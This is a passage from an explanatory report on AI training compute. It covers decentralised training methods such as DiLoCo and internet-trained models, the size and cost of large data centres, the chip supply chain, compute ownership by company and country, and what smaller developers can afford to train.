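The central program can continue with a single learner, but it works better if it waits briefly for others. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight learners on two generations of TPU whose speeds differed by at least 18%. Waiting for all eight left chips idle and reduced goodput to 84%. Continuing as soon as one was ready raised goodput to 100%, but lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait that fitted within the exchange's spare time kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back to 37.0.

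The team also simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year. That is several times the failure rate of the GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run, and it means a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips reached a goodput of 58%, while training with eight learners reached 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored an average of 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism without failures. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, so the goodput figures for larger clusters are simulated.

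Mixture-of-experts models also did about as well as they did with data parallelism, even though each learner can balance the load on its experts only over its own tokens. The largest had 3.8 billion active parameters.

Separate learners can also use spare chips at other sites for part of a run. In one test, four times as many chips were available for half of the computation. Training time fell by 38% with DiLoCo but by only 20% with data parallelism, which lost more time to bringing in new chips and exchanging gradients over long distances.

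*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, adds that DiLoCo copes well when contributors drop in and out or have different kinds of data. This helps companies with several sites, but it also makes it easier to train without the kind of large cluster that many proposed rules are designed to detect.

### Training over the internet

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect gave an early demonstration with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Approved contributors trained it on a trillion tokens with DiLoCo, using up to 112 H100s in 14 places. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed run with published details. Contributors trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, all of them active, on 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part.

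Each contributor trained for 30 steps and then compressed its weight changes in three ways:

- It kept only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values.
- It rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position.
- It saved whatever it had left out and added 95% of that to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes would eventually get through.

This takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits for every 4,096 values, or about 0.22 bits per value, which is 1/146 as much as 32-bit numbers. Changes to a trillion weights would fit into 27 gigabytes and take 22 seconds to upload at 10 gigabits per second, compared with 27 minutes for 16-bit weights. However, every contributor also has to download the changes from all the others, which would take about seven minutes per round with 20 contributors.

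Open participation also requires protection against useless or hostile contributions. A validator program measures how much a contributor's changes reduce the loss on small samples of data. If the changes help more on random data than on the contributor's assigned data, the contributor gets a negative score because it may have copied someone else's work. The software also rescales unusually large changes so that no single contributor can dominate a round.

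Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 scored 84.3% and Covenant-72B 80.6%. The two models used different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a sound model but does not rule out a loss of quality.

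In training compute, these runs are far behind the largest ones:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 36,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 16,000 times |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3,300 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,000 times |
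| MAI-Base-1, main phase | 962 billion (35 billion active) | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 150 times |

The gap has not been closing. When INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024, the largest known run had used about 800 times as much compute.

Memory is another obstacle to larger models. DiLoCo and its successors split the data between sites, but each site must still hold the whole model. Contributors to Covenant-72B each needed at least eight B200 GPUs, and its batch sizes imply that an average round had at most about 25 contributors. For a trillion-parameter model trained with AdamW, each contributor would need about 85 B200s, or 11 servers with fast links between them.

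*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which avoids this by using pipeline parallelism over the internet, so each contributor holds only part of the model. Over 40 days, 330 contributors joined and left, most of them with consumer GPUs. They processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster with the same rated computing power would have. Together, they did only as much useful arithmetic per second as about 18 of the GPUs that trained MAI-Base-1. A trillion-parameter mixture of experts would also be harder to divide this way. The training state for the experts in one layer of MAI-Base-1 takes about 390 gigabytes, while consumer GPUs typically have 32 gigabytes or less. Contributors would therefore have to split single layers and exchange tokens over the internet as well.

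### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, a model tries to solve problems, a grader scores its answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating answers. Copies of the model can do this without exchanging gradients or waiting for each other.

Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,864 GB300 chips. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, 4,096 of them (84%) generated answers, and the other 768 computed gradients from those answers. For each problem, the software first requested 16 answers. If the success rate was within a useful range, it requested 128 more, because the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. If a server failed while generating an answer, another took over the request, and the rest of the job continued.

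The two groups exchange little data except when the generators need new weights. An answer of up to about 128,000 tokens takes up only around half a megabyte as text. Microsoft's learners also reuse the generators' choice of experts for every token, which must be sent too. These choices add about 80 megabytes to the longest answers (39 layers with 8 choices each, at 2 bytes per choice), which still takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 10 gigabits per second.

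New weights are a much larger transfer. MAI-Thinking-1's take up 1.9 terabytes in 16 bits, or about 26 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A remote site would need only one copy, which it could then distribute over its own network. The generators don't need the latest weights all the time, either. Microsoft's learners send new ones only once every several updates, and in the meantime the generators continue with an older version of the model. To correct for this, the learners weight the answers by

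probability under the current model / probability under the model that generated the answer

The correction becomes unreliable if the two versions differ too much, so the generators can't fall too far behind, even over a slow link. Small numerical differences between the generating and learning software can also build up over a long answer. Microsoft therefore used 16-bit numbers in both instead of faster 8-bit formats.

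Microsoft doesn't say that it placed the two groups at different sites. Prime Intellect used a similar split over the internet in 2025, when outside contributors generated answers for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The learners are harder to separate from one another because they have to run the forward and backward passes through the full model and combine their gradients. Microsoft's 768 learning chips would therefore still have needed the fast links of an ordinary training cluster.

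## Who has the large clusters

The largest documented model trained over the internet used about a two-thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Developers who want to match the biggest runs therefore still need a frontier cluster, one large enough to train the most capable models of its time. Training GPT-6 Astra in three months, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 300,000 H100-equivalents at an MFU of 40%, or 600,000 at the 20% that Microsoft reached with MAI-Base-1. Pre-training alone may need fewer, because the estimate probably includes later stages of training.

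### Power, money and time

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its owner is SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, which was called xAI before SpaceX acquired it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs how the site grew from satellite images, company filings and visible cooling equipment:

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
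| February 2025 | land clearing begins | – | – |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The late-2026 size comes from Epoch AI's overview of large data centres. The cost in that row assumes the same cost per H100-equivalent as before. IT power is the capacity of the computing hardware alone, and cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50%.

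The June figures work out to about $32,000 and 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At those rates, a cluster of 300,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $10 to 19 billion and need 260 to 510 megawatts. MAI-Base-1 was trained on a much smaller cluster of 8,192 GPUs, which would cost about $680 million at the same rate as Colossus 2's first phase and needs about 17 megawatts.

SpaceXAI had its first 110,000 GPUs running within eight months of clearing the land, partly because it started with an existing building. It also generated much of its own electricity, using natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch suggests it may have put them there to get permission to run them sooner. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company is also building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant.

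Few other sites come close in size:

| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

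New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer GPUs. Power is therefore only a rough guide to compute. The power figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In early November, the ranking still had New Carlisle first, ahead of Colossus 2.

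The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A single training run may use only part of a site's capacity, since owners often divide a site among several customers and many smaller jobs. If SpaceXAI could use all of Colossus 2 for one run at Microsoft's MFU, the run would match GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute in about five weeks.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's 8-bit speed. Using 16-bit speeds would give almost the same result for a GB200, but once Rubin sites open, the totals will rise faster than 16-bit capacity.

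### The chip supply chain

Money and electricity are not enough if the chips are unavailable. An accelerator combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the data. Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. A handful of companies dominate each step:

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
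| Chip design | Nvidia | about two-thirds of AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | about 90% of production |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | nearly all leading AI chips use its CoWoS process |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | the only commercial supplier |

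The figure for TSMC's share of advanced logic comes from Epoch AI. TSMC's share of the wider made-to-order chip market, which includes older and simpler chips, was a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

The HBM market is changing faster. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the shares in the table, which add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier. Samsung may since have overtaken it. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein based these estimates on regional export statistics, so they are less reliable than the companies' own accounts would be.

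The component in shortest supply has changed over time. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, but had to wait for new production capacity to get more memory or packaging.

Chip packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its monthly CoWoS packaging capacity from about 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and Zeng (2026) gives a new target of 125,000. Memory became scarcer as packaging capacity grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that new US export controls cut Chinese buyers off from high-bandwidth memory, but US demand grew so quickly that it absorbed nearly all the supply. Memory's share of AI chip component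 costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and an operating margin of 80%, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (2026). Advanced logic may be the next bottleneck, because Nvidia's Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI chips will take up a larger share of capacity. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that supply was already tight in mid-2026.

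A new developer therefore can't simply order a frontier cluster, even with enough money. The quickest way to get one is usually to rent from a company that already has the chips.

### Owning, renting and using

Colossus 2 shows why ownership is a poor guide to who trains on a cluster. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing of May 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 there, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1. The payments could total about $45 billion, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

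Colossus 1 was less useful to SpaceX than its size suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with latency and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 newer Blackwell GPUs. This mix is awkward for a single synchronised training run, but a tenant can run separate jobs on each type.

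Google also rents AI compute, although it probably owns more than any other company. From October 2026 it rents 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If these are Blackwell GPUs, as Epoch presumes, Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. The rent would cover the capital cost of Colossus 2's first 110,000 GPUs in about ten months, excluding electricity and other running costs.

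Most owners of large clusters are very large cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The data cover chips from the main designers, don't include every owner, and end before SpaceX's expansion in 2026.

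OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google and Meta own far more hardware than their AI laboratories use. Both also need chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents out a large part of its hardware.

### How much the leading developers use

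Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers had for research, training and running models at the end of 2025. The figures for 2024 come mostly from the accompanying documentation.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
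| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All figures are in H100-equivalents. The total rose about fourfold in a year, from 1.5 million to 6.1 million. Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could rank higher, because their ranges overlap almost completely.

The quality of the evidence varies widely between developers. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the number of chips from this figure by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling. Epoch thinks there is only a 10% chance that they do, but if so, the estimate would fall to just over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending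 of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from an investor memo in which OpenAI guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips, which gives an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The result looks high given Anthropic's reported cloud spending, which was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo implies about 75% as much power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips are cheaper to rent, which could explain the difference. The New Carlisle site alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so a total of around a million is plausible.

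For Google DeepMind, Epoch multiplies Google's fleet by the share already installed and by the share that DeepMind used:

5.0 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.58 million

Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use about 35% of that half and that DeepMind accounts for 57% of the other half. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

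The calculation for Meta is similar. About 74% of its 2.3 million H100-equivalents were probably installed, and its laboratory used perhaps half of those, plus a little rented capacity. Epoch describes its range for the laboratory's share as rough and "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's total is the most certain because most of it comes from chip counts in company filings. But Epoch gives a total of 635,000 in its documentation, slightly more than in the launch post, and allows that part of another cluster may already have been running.

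Another difficulty is deciding whose compute to count when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips used this way, so Epoch counts them in Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used this way, so Epoch leaves them out. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total.

None of these totals measures the largest training run a developer could do. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for users and about half for research and development. Epoch's earlier work found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs.

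### Under half of the world's compute

Organizations other than the leading developers also use large numbers of AI chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI used 6.1 million, which would be 38% of the running capacity.

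If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were running. Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips in service, so the five developers' combined use would fall to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the total. Epoch's conclusion that they probably used less than half holds in both cases, but only narrowly with the six-month delay. Other language-model developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific models account for much of the rest.

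That leaves room for the leaders to grow faster than the industry, but only for a few years. As a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch supposes that two companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, start with 20% of the world's compute. Their capacity quadruples every year, while the world's total triples. Their share is then

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
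| Combined share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 80% of the world's total after 4.8 years and 100% after 5.6. The starting point is realistic, since the estimates for the two companies add up to about 18% of the 16 million chips in service. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years.

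AI companies may not be able to keep quadrupling their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. But much of the world's remaining compute is tied up in long contracts, so gaining a larger share could become expensive. Rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

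Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can't grow much faster than the total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its capacity every year. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, a common estimate, annual spending would have to triple:

growth in spending = 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1

Recent experience is somewhat more favourable. In 2025 the world's compute tripled while the largest buyers raised their capital spending by about 70%, which suggests that a dollar bought almost 1.8 times as much compute as the year before. Even at that rate of improvement, spending would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Under the two rates of spending growth, $1 trillion in 2027 would become between $5 trillion and $9.5 trillion in 2029, or very roughly 5 to 9% of today's world output.

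Epoch concludes that this would be possible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' growth has to slow from the fourfold yearly rate of recent years. Progress would still continue, because even constant spending keeps adding chips, newer chips are better, and developers can improve their methods with the compute they have.

### Ownership by country

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, and their share has been shrinking. That total is slightly less than the estimate for Anthropic alone, and it is split among many companies. Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

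The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. Even if all of them were H100s, they would add only about a tenth to the Chinese total. Foreign rentals are harder to assess because the estimate counts chips towards their owners' countries.

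US companies owned at least 74%, counting only the five large owners and SpaceX's two Colossus sites. Most of the 99 large sites that Epoch tracks are also in the United States, 15 of them in Texas, but some of the biggest projects are elsewhere. Stargate UAE, which belongs to the Emirati company G42 and will serve OpenAI, should have about 250,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 2 million by 2028. A site at Johor Bahru in Malaysia already had about 280,000 in early 2026, twice as many as Alibaba's large site at Zhangbei in China.

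### What could slow the building

Building at this rate depends increasingly on outside finance. AI capital spending was on course to reach nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US economic output, and it took up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Further growth will require more borrowing or new investors, and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 makes both harder to get on good terms. Contracts such as Anthropic's with SpaceX give lenders limited security, because the income can stop after 90 days while the debt on the chips remains.

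Electricity is a more physical limit. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. SpaceX plans to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, of which 3.6 are under construction (*Elon Is Doing It Again*, 2026). But SpaceX would have to build about ten times the present capacity of Colossus 2 in less time than Colossus 2 has taken.

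On-site turbines let a developer start before the grid can supply a new site, as SpaceXAI did in Memphis. But the turbines need their own permits, and residents can contest them, as they can contest power lines and data centres. Such delays would affect the largest projects most. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to be the largest by planned power, is due to reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, almost three times San Diego's average electricity demand.

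## What can be trained without a frontier cluster

MAI-Base-1's main training phase took three weeks and used as much GPU time as Colossus 2 provides in about seven hours. A developer can therefore train a trillion-parameter model without a frontier cluster. Whether it can compete with the leading developers depends on what it has to pay for besides the final run and how much it can learn from companies with more compute.

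### The price of one run

MAI-Base-1's run of about 510 hours on 8,192 GPUs comes to 4.2 million GPU-hours. In early December 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave charged $55.08 an hour for four GB200 GPUs without a long-term commitment, or $13.77 per GPU. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed the same four GPUs at $42.00 a year earlier, so the price has risen by 31%. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives two lower rates from a model of cloud costs, and Google's contract with SpaceX gives a fourth price, if its GPUs are of the same generation:

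| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | Price of 4.2 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a very large owner | $1.86 | $8 million |
| Retail rate in the cost model | $4.00 | $17 million |
| Google's contract with SpaceX | about $11.50 | $48 million |
| CoreWeave's list price | $13.77 | $58 million |

The $4.00 rate matches long contracts from August 2025. Google's much newer contract suggests that even very large customers now pay close to list price. An owner pays less than a seventh of the list price if it keeps its chips busy for years, but it must first raise about $680 million for a cluster like Microsoft's.

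Training GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest runs, took an estimated 150 times as much compute, which would cost between $1.2 billion and $8.6 billion at the same prices and efficiency.

### What the price of the run leaves out

Experiments are the largest cost left out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI took the total from reports of OpenAI's spending and estimated the cost of each final run itself, excluding trial runs. If the same 10% applied to MAI-Base-1, the full cost would be between $80 million and $580 million. It could be lower, because OpenAI was exploring new methods and a follower can skip many of the failures.

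Microsoft's process gives an idea of what individual experiments cost. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a "ladder" of models of increasing size, all trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team first fits a curve to the results of its current design:

L = A · C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A, α and E are constants. If a proposed design reaches a loss L′ with compute C′, the curve shows how much compute the current design would need to match it. Dividing the two amounts gives the efficiency gain:

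efficiency gain = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

A result of 1.1 means the current design would need 10% more compute. Accepted changes become part of the baseline for the next comparison.

The table shows the estimated cost of testing one idea, assuming 150 tokens per active parameter, Microsoft's 20% MFU and CoreWeave's list price. Small models usually use GPUs less efficiently, so the true costs are probably higher.

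| Largest model on the ladder, active parameters | Total compute of the ladder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | $67,000 |
| 6.1 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | $430,000 |
| 21.7 billion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | $3.7 million |

A small company could afford dozens of the cheapest tests, but *MAI-Thinking-1* warns that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute increases. A developer that can only afford to test on small models will therefore adopt some changes that do nothing at full size, and may not find out until its one large run.

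Post-training can cost as much as pre-training. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GPUs, which would cost $1.6 million a day at the GB200 list price. At that rate, 36 days would cost as much as the pre-training run. Microsoft also used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into one model.

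Running the model after training is a further expense. The weights of MAI-Base-1 fit on 12 GB200 GPUs, so renting enough GPUs for a single copy costs $1.4 million a year at list price. Serving many users takes far more hardware, and OpenAI used about half its compute for this in 2025, though users also bring in revenue.

### Smaller developers' runs

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known example of a large model trained cheaply. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The company put the cost at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek noted in its technical report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the press coverage left that out.

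The start-up Arcee trained Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens. Those figures imply 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the main phase of MAI-Base-1. According to The Decoder, the run took 33 days on 2,048 B300 GPUs, and the project cost about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. The $20 million also covered salaries, data and other models. At CoreWeave's current list price of $18.80 per B300-hour, the GPU time for Trinity Large alone would have cost $30 million, so Arcee must have paid much less than that.

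The GPUs averaged about 9% of their rated 16-bit speed over the 33 days, half of Microsoft's average including lost time. The difference is probably due partly to the model's smaller matrices and partly to running on new hardware with fewer engineers. Interconnects quotes Arcee as saying it had little pre-training experience when it started.

Arcee also relied on partners. Prime Intellect managed the cluster, and DatologyAI prepared the data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Most of this text came from language models rewriting good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Microsoft, by contrast, used no synthetic text in pre-training MAI-Base-1 and tried to remove any AI-generated material from its sources.

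Sirovatka and colleagues say they emphasized stability so heavily because their time and compute were limited. The same limits affected other decisions. Arcee used fewer, larger experts because they ran faster. It trained its smaller model, Trinity Mini, on sequences no longer than the 128,000 tokens the model was meant to handle, although tests on an even smaller model had shown that training on longer sequences worked better.

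Arcee also changed how it assembled training batches in the middle of the main run. Long documents had been filling several sequences in a row, so some batches contained too much of one kind of text. A new buffer drew pieces at random from many documents instead. In a small test, a model without the buffer needed about twice the batch size to get an equally smooth loss. Arcee didn't want to wait for its next model to use the buffer, so it introduced it for the last 15% of training. A new data mix started at the same time, which made it hard to tell how much each change had helped. A company that could afford a second run could have tested them separately.

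### Fitting a large model on fewer GPUs

Memory often determines the smallest cluster that can train a model. *Mixture-of-Parallelisms* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can train or fine-tune trillion-parameter models on just under 12 servers with eight H200 GPUs each. Even 12 of these servers have only about 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, less than the 16 terabytes of training state, so the software also uses the host computers' memory. It divides the work differently for different layers and stages of training. It processed 4.7 to 8.2 times as many tokens per GPU as a well-tuned version of FSDP.

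A cluster of 96 H200s is enough for fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a small amount of new data. At an MFU of 20%, the cluster could train a model like MAI-Base-1 on 10 billion tokens in about 30 hours, for $24,000 at CoreWeave's prices. The main phase of pre-training would take the same cluster ten years.

*TRANSIT* (Kim, Satchanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of GPUs needed in a different way. Existing software can already keep part of the training state in the host's memory, but it tends to copy the same data back and forth repeatedly. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 16 GPUs instead of 24, this copying slowed each GPU by up to 38%.

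TRANSIT counts the operations a GPU launches during each update. Early in training, it lets the GPU copy in whatever data it needs, so the most frequently used data end up in the GPU's memory. After a set number of operations, TRANSIT stops the copying. The GPU then reads the remaining data directly from the host's memory, which makes each access slower but doesn't push other data out of the GPU's memory.

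In tests on up to 64 H100s, this allowed training on up to half as many GPUs, each running at more than 90% of its previous speed. In some cases, using 17 to 33% fewer GPUs even improved throughput, because the GPUs spent less time communicating. But with half the GPUs at 90% of their speed, training takes

1 / (0.5 × 0.9) = 2.2 times as long

and uses about 11% more GPU-hours. These methods lower the number of GPUs a developer needs to start, but not the amount of computing it has to pay for. They are most useful to groups that share a cluster. In simulations based on real job records, Kim and colleagues found that waiting times fell by 2 to 95%, depending on the size of the cluster.

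### Public supercomputers

Some public supercomputers are large enough for a full training run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The larger version of this model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters, all active, and the consortium trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 2025. That works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the main phase of MAI-Base-1. A public institution can therefore supply the compute for a trillion-parameter mixture of experts, although such a model is much harder to fit into memory than Apertus.

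Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At an MFU of 20%, the whole machine could do the arithmetic for MAI-Base-1's main phase in about 15 days, but it would need six years for GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. Many research projects share JUPITER, so none is likely to get the whole machine for two weeks.

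The US National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers computing time through grants since 2024. These grants suit experiments and fine-tuning better than pre-training a trillion-parameter model. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer can fit a model of that size, but its GPUs are much slower than Microsoft's.

### Can followers catch up without the compute?

People who see compute as the decisive barrier point out that money buys both larger final runs and more experiments that competitors can't see. Others reply that followers don't need to repeat those experiments. Epoch AI argues from its own estimate of OpenAI's spending that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can get similar results for a fraction of the cost.

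Developers without a frontier cluster can use published methods, such as the designs of DeepSeek's models, and can skip pre-training altogether by starting from published weights. However, Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data, so others can adapt these models but can't recreate them.

A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Microsoft accepts that distillation is faster, but argues that the abilities it produces are less robust and harder to steer in later training. It built MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models and reports that the model is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Catching up without distillation is therefore possible, at least for a company with Microsoft's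 resources.

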